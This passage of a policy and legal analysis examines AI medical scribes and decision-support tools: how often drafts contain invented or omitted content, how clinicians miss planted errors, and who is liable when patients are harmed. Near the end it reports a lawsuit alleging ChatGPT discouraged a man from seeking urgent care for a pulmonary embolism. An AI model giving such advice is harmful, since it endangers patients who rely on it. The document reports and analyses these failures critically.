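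When Fox and colleagues varied how strictly the models judged a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, so a lower rate in a newer study doesn't show that the software has improved. The team also asked a clinician outside the project to check some of the results. The clinician upheld all 12 errors drawn from the final list, but also four that the models had rejected. The researchers concede that clinicians asked to check a flag may simply accept it.

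Small error rates per sentence also add up over a note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study of 12,999 sentences in which 1.47% were invented, and 44% of those could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment. If such errors occur at random, about 18% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one that could affect diagnosis or treatment.

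Buyers have not always given accuracy much weight. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario (2026) reviewed the 20 scribes the province had approved for purchase. Each had written notes on the same two simulated visits. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine invented content, and 17 left out key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one test. Accuracy had counted for 4% of the total score, and a vendor could have been approved with a zero for accuracy. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, notes that these results apply to tools in use through the summer of 2025 and that the software changes quickly.

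Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison, written by a scribe vendor, in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes on the same visits. TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* reports a 2026 test of 11 AI scribes in which human note-takers scored higher on several measures of quality. The AI scribes were less consistent when there was background noise, a face mask or a non-native English speaker.

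### How much clinicians change

At UC Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in each AI draft and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. An untouched note may still have been read, since physicians had found no fault in about two-thirds of the drafts they graded, and even a careful reader would leave many of those alone. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, which must partly reflect differences in specialty and writing style. If a hospital used edit counts to find careless doctors, it would also flag doctors who like the software's prose.

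Many of the edits clinicians make to AI-drafted notes correct facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts and final versions of 200 edited notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved a change to a test, procedure or order, 30.3% a symptom and 27.3% a medication. Changes to wording and style were much less common. But the comparison can't show which errors clinicians missed, because an error left in the final note looks the same as correct text.

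The same group interviewed 30 clinicians about why they edit drafts (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). Seventeen talked about correcting inaccuracies, such as a draft that gave the patient a spouse's organ transplant, and 25 talked about meeting billing, legal and evidentiary standards. One clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" and called this "medico-legal protection." Most of the 25 may have had billing in mind, but the example shows that liability influences how some doctors review drafts. Hedging protects the doctor if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't help anyone notice an omission, such as missing warfarin.

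Reading a draft is quick, but correcting one can take several minutes. In one emergency department, the scribe's drafts had a median of 168 words, and reading all 248 would have taken 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each, according to *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other health care, reports that editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in a simulation. At the rate used in the running example, that much of a doctor's time costs $13.50.

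AI scribes don't necessarily free up time for checking, either. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* studied 164 emergency clinicians who wrote some notes with AI and some without. They spent a median of 19.2 minutes actively editing with AI and 18.4 without, a difference that could easily be chance. They finished AI-assisted notes sooner because they started them earlier.

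### Planted errors in patient messages

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, tested whether physicians would catch known errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 drafts and edited them as they saw fit. Four of the drafts contained a serious mistake. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

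In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four AI drafts that contained errors, and the average physician missed the errors in two-thirds of them. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five caught the one involving ketoacidosis. Only one physician caught all four. Afterward, 90% said they found the drafts trustworthy.

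Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty message without changing a word. At least 65% missed each mistake, so at least 20% of the physicians edited the message but left the mistake in. These physicians had already worked on the draft, so a rule that doctors must open and review every draft would not have helped their patients.

The simulation was small, and the physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient could be hurt. Unlike clinicians checking notes, they also had no memory of a visit to help them. But physicians may do worse in practice. Biro and colleagues suspect that those in the simulation let their guard down because most of the drafts were fine, and mistakes may be even rarer in practice. About one draft in five in the simulation contained a planted mistake, while about one in 19 at UC Davis contained a serious one.

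### Errors signed in a month

The UC Davis pilot and the simulation together allow a rough estimate of how many serious errors a doctor signs. The 31 physicians averaged 243 notes each over two months, or about 122 a month, which is five or six per working day. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, each doctor would receive about 6.5 such drafts a month.

Nobody has measured what share of the errors in scribe notes doctors miss. A pessimistic estimate, from the message simulation, is two-thirds. An optimistic one comes from older speech-recognition software, which types what a doctor dictates. *For the record* reports that human review cut the share of those notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, so about 12% of the notes with such an error still had one after review.

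| Physician in the pilot | Notes a month | Drafts with a serious error | Signed if 12% get through | Signed if two-thirds get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 122 | 6.5 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Busiest | 405 | 21.6 | 2.6 | 14.4 |

The average physician would therefore sign between one serious error every five weeks and one a week. The range is wide because errors are easier to catch in dictated notes than in scribe notes, and harder to catch in patient messages. A doctor who dictates a note has chosen the words and will often notice a wrong one, whereas a doctor answering a message has no conversation to check the reply against.

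Few of these errors would hurt anyone. The running example assumed one injury per 15,000 unread drafts, or one per 800 serious errors. On that assumption, the average physician who missed two-thirds of the serious errors would sign about one a week and injure a patient about once every 15 years. At the New York claim rate of 1.53%, such a physician would face a claim over one of these injuries about once in 1,000 years of practice, and so could go a whole career without learning that anything was wrong.

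Vendors don't hear much about these errors either. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied the comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, could leave about each draft. Physicians left written comments on 467 of 50,123 visits, and 415 of the 470 physicians left none. Among the comments related to safety, 18.5% concerned medication errors. Some physicians probably fixed mistakes without reporting them. Physicians also can't report mistakes they miss, so a vendor that relied on these comments would learn only about errors that physicians already catch.

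The threat of liability can prevent less harm when reading catches a smaller share of errors. In the running example, an unread draft carries about $33 of expected harm. If reading catches a third of it instead of three-quarters, it prevents $11 of harm, which still justifies two minutes of reading but not 4.5. The doctor would have to expect to bear 54% of the harm, instead of 24%, to have enough financial reason to read for even two minutes. Most of the remaining $22 of harm would fall on patients whose doctors had checked carefully. A doctor sued over one of those injuries would be close to a liability sink, although an expert could testify that most competent physicians miss such errors too.

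### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Doctors who consult software about a diagnosis can be misled even when they have learned how it fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to half of the physicians.

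Physicians given only correct AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group got the top diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, and the second in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only three of the second group's six recommendations were wrong. If those three cases account for the whole gap in top diagnoses, accuracy on them was about 29 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the software. If the other 30% were unaffected, a wrong recommendation lowered accuracy by about 41 points among those who consulted it.

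The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than working alone. Part of the gap between the groups could come from help that the second group didn't get. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that did include unaided work. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy to well below what they managed without AI. Correct advice made a right answer ten times as likely, though this figure must refer to the odds unless almost everyone answered wrongly without AI.

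An older mammography experiment found the same pattern among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience helped but didn't solve the problem. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures don't predict error rates in a clinic, because the AI system was fictitious and its suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a product clinics would buy.

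### When more suspicion makes decisions worse

Doctors can also err by trusting the software too little. They tend to override correct advice, particularly if they are highly trained, even after being told that the software is more accurate than they are. A review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, found that physicians working with medical AI did no better than the AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

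A hypothetical example shows why both findings can hold. Suppose software is right in 90 of every 100 cases, and overriding it always turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. A doctor who catches a third of the ten mistakes gains about three correct decisions. If the same doctor also overrides 5% of the 90 correct answers, the doctor loses between four and five, and patients would have done better with the software alone. To improve on the software, the doctor has to override fewer than 4% of its correct answers. If the software is right 98% of the time and the doctor still catches a third of its mistakes, the limit is under 0.7%.

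If the threat of liability makes doctors more suspicious of AI in general, it will help only if they can tell good advice from bad. The mock-juror results suggest that liability may instead push doctors toward agreeing with the AI, since jurors were hardest on radiologists who overruled a correct flag. Neither general distrust nor general agreement makes doctors better at spotting wrong answers.

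This argument applies less to notes, because the doctor who was in the room is usually a better authority on what the patient said. It also doesn't settle what happens in unusual cases, where a doctor who has examined the patient may have information that the software lacks.

### Which misses more effort can fix

Liability is most clearly useful against doctors who sign notes without reading them, because not reading is entirely a choice and the record system's log can often prove it. Nobody has good data on how often this happens, and it can't be inferred from the share of notes left unedited.

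Errors visible in the text are the next easiest to fix. A doctor who reads that a woman takes nifedipine for menstrual cramps, or that a telephone call included a physical examination, only has to notice that something is wrong. But some visible errors don't stand out. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, told TechTarget that "do" and "don't" sound alike and that confusing them can reverse a sentence's meaning. A scribe also recorded one of her patients as vegetarian because the patient had said she could try to eat more meat.

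Omissions are harder to catch than invented or wrong statements. Biro points out that a doctor has to recall the conversation to notice an omission, whereas an invented or wrong statement is there on the page. Recall fades as the doctor sees more patients, and the UC Davis physicians typically graded a draft about four hours after the visit. Clinicians do catch some omissions. In the emergency department study they added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted none, and some of those interviewed at UC Irvine routinely add the symptoms a patient denied having. Clinicians are probably best at noticing when a draft lacks something they always write down.

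How many errors a careful reader can catch depends on how common omissions are. Omissions made up 69% of the errors in Biro's test of scribes but only 23% in the audit by Fox and colleagues. A reader who caught every error except omissions would catch 31% of errors in Biro's test and 77% in Fox's audit. The running example's three-quarters catch rate is therefore possible, but only with a nearly perfect reader and a mix of errors like the one in Fox's audit.

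However carefully clinicians check before signing, they can't see information that the software used or ignored but didn't show them. The emergency physician who never sees the triage score can't correct it. Clinicians can check some output, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. Checking a sepsis warning properly might mean going back through a day of laboratory results, and few doctors would have the time.

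Fatigue lies somewhere between the two. A doctor can decide to read the last draft of the day as carefully as the first but can't sustain that care through 18 drafts, most of which are fine. Spending two minutes on each would take the busiest UC Davis physician about 37 minutes a day. Andrews worries that clinics will fill the time scribes save with more work, leaving less protected time for review. The clinic sets the schedule, so pressure on the individual doctor can do little to change it. More accurate software won't necessarily help, because errors become harder to spot as they become rarer.

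### Designs that may catch more

The most promising change is to have software check clinicians' work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that alerted clinicians to possible problems during real visits. In visits that set off more alerts, clinicians with the tool spent time responding to them and made fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. That comparison relied on GPT-4.1, an AI model, to judge the errors, and physicians might have judged them differently. Clinicians rated only about one in eight of the tool's responses, and approved of 94.5% of those.

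This arrangement uses the strengths of both. The clinician forms a view while talking to the patient, and the software, which doesn't get tired, checks for reasons to doubt it. False alarms take little of the clinician's time, as long as there aren't too many.

A similar check on AI-drafted notes could compare the recording with the draft. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. But a companion paper by the same group reports that such checkers, like human readers, are much better at verifying what a note contains than at noticing what it leaves out. For the bookkeeper, a simpler program might work better, one that compares the draft's medicine list with the pharmacy's and flags for the doctor any drug on only one of them.

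Adding video to an AI scribe can also reduce omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound while a clinician took simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and only ten of those were omissions. The other 36 were wrong entries, including an allergy to prawns that it recorded as no known allergies. Some would be hard to catch by reading the note, because a doctor who sees a dose of 160 mg has little reason to suspect that the box was labelled 145 mg.

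Training and explanations have a weaker record. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still followed bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the software's reasons does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

Asking doctors to commit to a view before they see the software's is a plausible remedy, and jurors judged radiologists who had done so less harshly. It is unclear how many errors this prevents. Neither the Pakistani trial nor the mammography experiment compared doctors who answered first with doctors who saw the advice first. For notes, the equivalent would be typing the diagnosis, medicines and plan in a few words before opening the draft. The doctor could then look for omissions by comparing two lists, though this would take up some of the time the scribe was meant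 to save.

Ontario's auditor general recommended that scribe software require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the Ontario Medical Association, had issued guidelines on reviewing drafts, but the software did not require this confirmation. A doctor in a hurry could press a confirmation button without reading the note, so the button would mostly create evidence against the doctor. Confirming each medicine with the patient before signing would take longer, but the patient could supply a drug name that both the software and the doctor had missed.

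## Can an injured patient prove what caused the harm, and whom can they sue?

If the software and the doctor both miss an error, the injured patient has to prove whose carelessness caused the harm. That gets harder as more people and programs handle the same information. Whose carelessness patients can prove also determines who faces the threat of a suit.

### One missing allergy

Another invented case shows what an injured patient can and can't prove. A 34-year-old teacher tells her family doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell shut. The clinic's ambient scribe leaves this out of its draft, and the doctor signs the draft unread. A month later the teacher returns with a sinus infection and sees one of the doctor's colleagues. The clinic's decision-support software searches her chart, finds no allergy and suggests amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The colleague orders it, and a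 pharmacist dispenses it. The teacher doesn't recognize the name. Minutes after the first pill her throat closes, and the lack of oxygen damages her brain. The harm is valued at $500,000.

Under the but-for test, which American courts generally apply, a defendant's carelessness caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The teacher has to show that care would more likely than not have prevented her injury. An injury can have several but-for causes, so none of her possible defendants can avoid liability just by showing that somebody else could have caught the mistake.

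| Possible defendant | Alleged carelessness | Would care have prevented the injury? | Weakest point of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | Signed the note unread | Only if reading would have revealed the omission | Causation |
| Colleague | Ordered the drug without asking about allergies | Almost certainly | Breach, since doctors normally rely on the chart |
| Pharmacist | Dispensed it without asking about allergies | Almost certainly | Breach, if the pharmacy's own records showed no allergy |
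| Scribe's developer | Sold software that drops allergies | Probably | Proof of a defect |
| Decision-support developer | Suggested amoxicillin | Unclear, since it is a common choice anyway | Defect and causation |

If the clinic employs both doctors, it is liable for the negligence of either, and the teacher can sue it without settling which of them was more to blame.

Causation is easiest to prove against the pharmacist and the colleague. If either had asked about allergies, the teacher would have said "penicillin", so the jury has little to guess about. It is harder to prove against the family doctor, even though the record system may show that the note was open for only nine seconds. The teacher must show that if the doctor had read the note, the doctor would have noticed the omission, the software would have issued a warning from the corrected chart, and the colleague would have heeded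 it.

Suppose the doctor had a 75% chance of noticing, and the other two steps together had an 80% chance of working. Reading would then have prevented the injury 60% of the time, and the teacher would prove causation. If the doctor had only a one-in-three chance of noticing, about the rate at which physicians caught planted errors in the patient-message simulation, the figure would fall to 27% and the teacher would fail to prove causation.

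Jurors judge a particular doctor and a particular note, so averages don't decide the case. An expert could testify that family doctors record allergies so routinely that a blank would stand out. The teacher's lawyer can also argue that the careless act was failing to confirm allergies with the patient before signing. The teacher would have repeated her warning, so this check would almost certainly have worked. A professional rule requiring it would make injuries rarer and claims easier to prove.

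The decision-support software is harder to blame for its advice, because the advice fit the chart it searched. The patient has a better claim over what the software displayed. If the chart had no allergy information and the screen showed "no known allergies", the developer's software presented missing information as evidence that the patient had no allergies. A colleague who saw "allergies not recorded" might have asked about them.

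A law firm's overview, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, explains that a wrong output may come from the tool, from the way a clinician used it, or from both, and that something else entirely may have caused the injury. In the teacher's case, the cause is unusually clear because almost nobody disputes that penicillin can close an allergic patient's throat. In the bookkeeper's case, warfarin alone might have caused the bleed, so she would have to prove the medical cause before she could argue that the software was at fault.

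### When carelessness only lowers the odds

The more-likely-than-not rule can distort a doctor's incentive to read drafts. In the running example, an unread draft causes about $33 of expected harm. If reading catches three-quarters of the harmful errors, a doctor who skips it is liable for the whole $33, although reading would have prevented only $25. If reading catches a third, the doctor owes nothing, although reading would have prevented $11 of harm for $6 of time. A court that relied on average catch rates would stop penalizing unread notes once software errors became hard enough to spot. These liability figures assume that every injured patient files a claim, but very few do.

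Some states soften the rule by treating a lost chance of recovery as an injury in itself. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a delay in diagnosing lung cancer had cut a man's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. The Washington Supreme Court allowed the claim, although it would have failed the but-for test because he would probably have died anyway. Damages proportional to the 14 percentage points he lost would be $70,000 for a $500,000 harm. Other states reject this approach, as did the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a patient's chance had fallen from 42% to 25%.

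This doctrine could matter a good deal in image-reading cases, because a patient whose radiologist overruled a correct flag for cancer may already have had a less than even chance of survival. It probably wouldn't help the teacher. A proportional award for her 27% chance would be about $133,000, but courts have mostly reserved the doctrine for patients who were already ill and lost a chance of getting better. She was healthy, and she lost a chance that somebody would notice a missing line in a note.

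Proportional awards would also give doctors a better reason to read drafts. If reading works as a check a third of the time, a doctor who skipped it would owe a third of the harm. That comes to $11 per draft, which equals the harm that reading prevents. However, proportional awards would also lead to many more small claims that depend on disputed percentages.

### Dividing one award among several defendants

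Suppose the teacher wins $500,000, and the jury puts 30% of the fault on the family doctor, 10% on the colleague, 20% on the pharmacist and 40% on the scribe's developer. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that defendant can try to recover the others' shares. Where each defendant owes only its own share, she collects the developer's $200,000 only if she wins against the developer.

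In either kind of state, her lawyer may decide not to sue the developer, even though it has the largest share of the fault. Software experts and a fight over trade secrets might cost $100,000. Where each defendant owes only its own share of the damages, a claim against the developer with a 30% chance of success adds $60,000 to the expected award. Under joint and several liability it adds almost nothing, because the doctors' and pharmacist's insurance can already cover the $500,000.

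A defendant that paid the full award could sue the developer, but for a single claim it would face the same costs as the patient. A malpractice insurer with thirty similar claims about one AI scribe could spread those costs across them.

The teacher may bear some of the loss too. A jury might think that someone with a dangerous allergy should ask what she is taking. If it assigned her 10% of the fault, her award would fall to $450,000 in most states, and in a few, any fault would end her claim.

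### What the records can prove

AI gives patients evidence that was rare in earlier malpractice cases. In a dispute over a conversation, an injured patient and a doctor used to have only their memories and a short note written by one of them. The teacher's visits may have left five more records.

| Record | What it could show | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of the visit | Whether she mentioned penicillin | The clinic may have deleted it |
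| The scribe's first draft | Whether the software left the allergy out or the doctor cut it | The system may keep only the signed version |
| Log of opening and signing | How long the doctor had the note open | An open note is not necessarily a read one |
| Decision-support log | What the software searched and suggested | It may not preserve what the screen displayed |
| Pharmacy record | Whether anyone asked about allergies | Staff may tick the box by habit |

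The teacher disputes the signed note, which is also the main record of the visit. Jurors tend to trust a note from the day of the visit over a patient's memory two years later. Her account is compatible with a note that omits allergies, but not with one in which the software has written "denies drug allergies." *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026) gives a similar hypothetical from the physician Sarah Matt. An approved note describing something nobody discussed becomes evidence two years after the visit, when the vendor may no longer exist.

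The note can also weaken the doctor's defense. Legal commentators treat an electronic signature as a statement that the physician reviewed the note and vouches for it, Shryock reports. If the doctor stands by the note, that means claiming that the teacher never mentioned her allergy, which the audio may disprove. Blaming the software means admitting to having signed without checking. The safest answer is that the doctor read the draft carefully and missed the gap, as competent doctors sometimes do. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), made that argument easier when he told the magazine that after 49 perfect notes, no human would be fully attentive to the fiftieth.

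Some hospitals don't keep the log needed to check such an answer. UCSF, where about 70% of physicians use an AI scribe, has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it. Because the teacher has the burden of proof, a missing log mostly hurts her case.

Audio would be better evidence than any log, but patients may have trouble getting it. The AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* (2026) reports that a Washington State judge, in one of the first US rulings on the subject, held that a patient had no right to an AI scribe's recording. The judge reasoned that the clinic made the recording for administrative purposes and that it resembled a doctor's handwritten notes. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes a patient's fight for the recording of a telehealth visit and suggests that more such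 litigation may follow.

A patient who has already sued can usually demand relevant evidence from the other side, whether or not it counts as part of the medical record. But the teacher's lawyer has to decide whether to take the case before the clinic has to hand anything over, and without the audio, the lawyer has only her account to set against a signed note. By the time she sues, the clinic may have erased the recording under an ordinary deletion policy. Courts rarely punish that kind of deletion unless the clinic should have expected a lawsuit.

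Keeping the audio would also protect careful doctors. If the teacher had never mentioned penicillin, the recording would quickly end her claim against the family doctor. About half the claims in the New York study involved no medical injury, and some of the doctors presumably spent years defending themselves. With better records, the threat of a suit would fall more often on the people who deserve it. But hospitals have a reason to delete recordings, because a leak of private conversations would harm patients and lead to more suits.

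### Why developers are hard to reach

A claim against a developer can fail for several reasons unrelated to the quality of the software. In the most systematic study of the question, Mello and Guha screened 803 US court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, both in health care and outside it. They published the study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* and summarize it in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024). Few of the decisions concern modern AI, but courts don't seem to distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about a drug-ordering screen may control a later case about a language model.

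Most patients in the medical cases were harmed in one of three ways. In some cases, the software used to manage care was faulty. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a confusing screen led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't, and the court upheld the claim that the design was defective. In others, patients were harmed after clinicians relied on software to make a decision. In a third group, software inside a device malfunctioned or someone set it up incorrectly. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, an infusion pump delivered a fatal dose of morphine because of a reprogramming mistake.

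The teacher's lawyer would like to use product liability law, which doesn't require proof that the developer was careless. Courts have hesitated to apply it to clinical software because they see the software only as advice to a doctor and because software is not a tangible object. In a case outside medicine, one court held that algorithms aren't products and that such a suit might threaten free speech. Other courts have let patients sue developers for negligence instead. Mello and Guha expect developers' liability to vary by state and by contract.

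Even where product liability applies, most states require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed and that the developer could have foreseen the injury. Mello and Guha found that patients often lose because they point only to the error and don't show courts how and why it happened. The claim in *Lowe* succeeded because anyone could see what was wrong with the screen. The teacher might make a similar argument about a scribe that leaves the allergy line blank instead of prompting the doctor to ask, since that is a specific flaw with an obvious alternative. Her case would be much weaker if she argued that the language model should have understood her better, because no one can say which part of the model failed.

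The patient could try to prove a flaw statistically by having experts run the same recording through the same version of the scribe 100 times. If it omitted the allergy 40 times, she would have good evidence of a flaw. If it omitted the allergy once, the developer would call it a rare failure that the doctor should have caught. The test requires the original recording and that version of the software, and the developer may have kept neither.

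Developers also rely on the learned-intermediary rule, which courts created mainly for prescription drugs. A drug maker normally meets its duty to warn by warning the physician, who then decides what the patient needs to know. A scribe company could argue that it told doctors to review every draft, and that the doctor stands between it and the patient. The rule covers claims about inadequate warnings, not bad design, and it protects the company only if its warning to doctors was adequate. Doctors learn much less from "Please review for accuracy" than from "about one draft in six leaves something out", which is roughly what the UC Davis physicians found. The analogy with drugs is imperfect because a physician picks a drug for a particular patient, whereas a hospital usually picks the scribe for everyone.

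Federal law protects a small group of makers more completely. Congress barred states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from the FDA's. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's artery during heart surgery. The US Supreme Court held that the patient could not challenge the device's safety under state law, because it had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that reached the market through the 510(k) process, because that process tests equivalence to an existing device rather than safety.

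Nearly all AI devices reached the market through 510(k), and by 2024 only three had received premarket approval. The Supreme Court hasn't said which rule covers devices that took a third route, for new products of low or moderate risk. An AI scribe that isn't a device gets no protection from this law. In that respect the law is sensible, because it shields a developer from lawsuits only if the developer has gone through the most demanding regulation.

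The contract between the developer and the clinic can matter more than any of these doctrines, and it typically limits the developer's liability. The teacher never signed it, so it can't waive her rights, but it can influence a court's view of what the developer agreed to do, as an Alabama case illustrates.

### What the HeartWise court decided

In August 2015, 29-year-old Josh Sampson went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, to learn whether he had inherited the kind of heart defect that had killed his father eight months before. The clinic belonged to two family doctors and used a screening program licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff ran several tests, including a limited ultrasound of the heart, and sent the measurements to HeartWise. HeartWise employees typed them into software that rated each result normal or abnormal under preset rules. One of the doctors testified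 that nobody interpreted the ultrasound images before Josh died, and that he didn't believe they went to HeartWise.

The report listed the ultrasound as normal. Josh's mother said a nurse practitioner told him he had a clean bill of health. In October he collapsed at home and died. An autopsy attributed his death to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. His widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors, and the trial judge ruled against her on everything.

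In Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), the justices upheld part of that ruling and reversed the rest.

| Allegation | Result on appeal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise was negligent | Lost | She had no evidence that it did its own job badly |
| HeartWise committed fraud | Revived | The family may have relied on its website in choosing the clinic |
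| The clinic committed fraud | Lost | Josh saw its HeartWise sign only after he had arrived for the appointment |
| The doctors and clinic were negligent | Revived | They had never asked the trial judge to dismiss this claim |

The license explains only part of the outcome, although Bettelheim's summary says it saved HeartWise. It said that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray that a doctor must interpret. The Alabama Supreme Court used the license to work out who was responsible for what. The doctors were responsible for diagnosing Josh and referring him to a heart specialist. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate rules in its software. Alicia had not alleged a mistake in either, and none of her experts testified to one.

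Her cardiologist defended the company, saying that the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. She argued on appeal that the program was badly designed, but she hadn't made that claim in her complaint. The justices added that her allegations were about medical care, which a state malpractice statute governs, and both sides agreed that the statute didn't cover HeartWise.

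The decision therefore leaves more room for claims against developers than a short summary suggests. An AI scribe that omits an allergy has done its assigned job badly, just as a HeartWise employee would have by mistyping a measurement. In an Alabama court, the teacher could argue that her claim falls within the developer's responsibilities. She would still need an expert to show that the omission came from carelessness, and other states' courts don't have to follow Alabama's.

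The fraud claim shows that a license between companies doesn't protect a developer from being sued over what it tells the public. HeartWise's brochure promised a program that "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and the family testified that they had looked at its website before booking. The evidence was thin, and one justice would have dismissed the claim because Josh had written "Sister" when a form asked how he had heard of the clinic. The teacher has no such claim, because her clinic chose the scribe and she never saw an advertisement for it.

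How closely a doctor must check software also remains undecided in Alabama, though some accounts imply that the ruling established more about doctors' duties. The justices revived Alicia's claim against the physicians for a procedural reason and didn't consider its merits. Mello and Guha write that the claim went forward on the allegation that the physicians should have scrutinized the software's result or reached the right answer on their own, which is roughly what Alicia alleged.

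In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, another of the 51 decisions, patients said the hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because that software handled administrative functions, they could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. If a court treated scribes the same way, the teacher might be able to sue her clinic for carelessly choosing and maintaining the scribe, and avoid the damage caps and expert requirements that apply only to malpractice. The Washington judge's description of scribe audio as administrative might help her argue this, though drafting a medical note is much closer to medical care than updating a microscope's software.

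### The suits of 2025 and 2026

No court is publicly known to have heard a case like the teacher's. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reported in September that no public malpractice case had involved an AI scribe. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told Brady "that doesn't mean there are zero," which is reasonable because many claims end in confidential settlements.

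Patients have sued over being recorded, however, and these suits do not require them to prove that the software injured anyone. A class action in November 2025 accused Sharp HealthCare in San Diego of secretly using an AI tool to record visits, according to *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips. A 2026 suit makes similar allegations against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, which used a scribe made by Abridge.

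California's law against secret recording lets a person claim $5,000 per violation without showing any other loss, which makes these claims much easier to bring. The doctors at the hospital in the running example sign 200,000 unread drafts a year. On the best estimate of how often negligent injuries lead to payment, the avoidable injuries would cost the hospital about $56,000 a year. Twelve patients with valid recording claims would cost it more. A hospital that responded only to lawsuits would therefore work on its consent forms and do very little to make its notes accurate.

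A suit against OpenAI tests whether a software company is liable for medical advice its product gives a patient without a doctor involved. Scott Winters of Florida says ChatGPT delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks blood flow to the lungs, by discouraging him from seeking urgent care (The News International, *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims*, 2026). The complaint also accuses the company of practicing medicine without a license (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).

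These are allegations, and Winters will have to show that he would have gone to a hospital sooner and that earlier treatment would have spared him harm. In other ways his case is simpler than the teacher's. The saved conversation should show what the software told him and when, and OpenAI can't point to a physician who should have checked the answer. If developers turn out to face more liability when they advise patients directly, they will have a legal reason to sell to clinics instead, where a doctor's signature protects them.

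### Europe makes developers easier to sue

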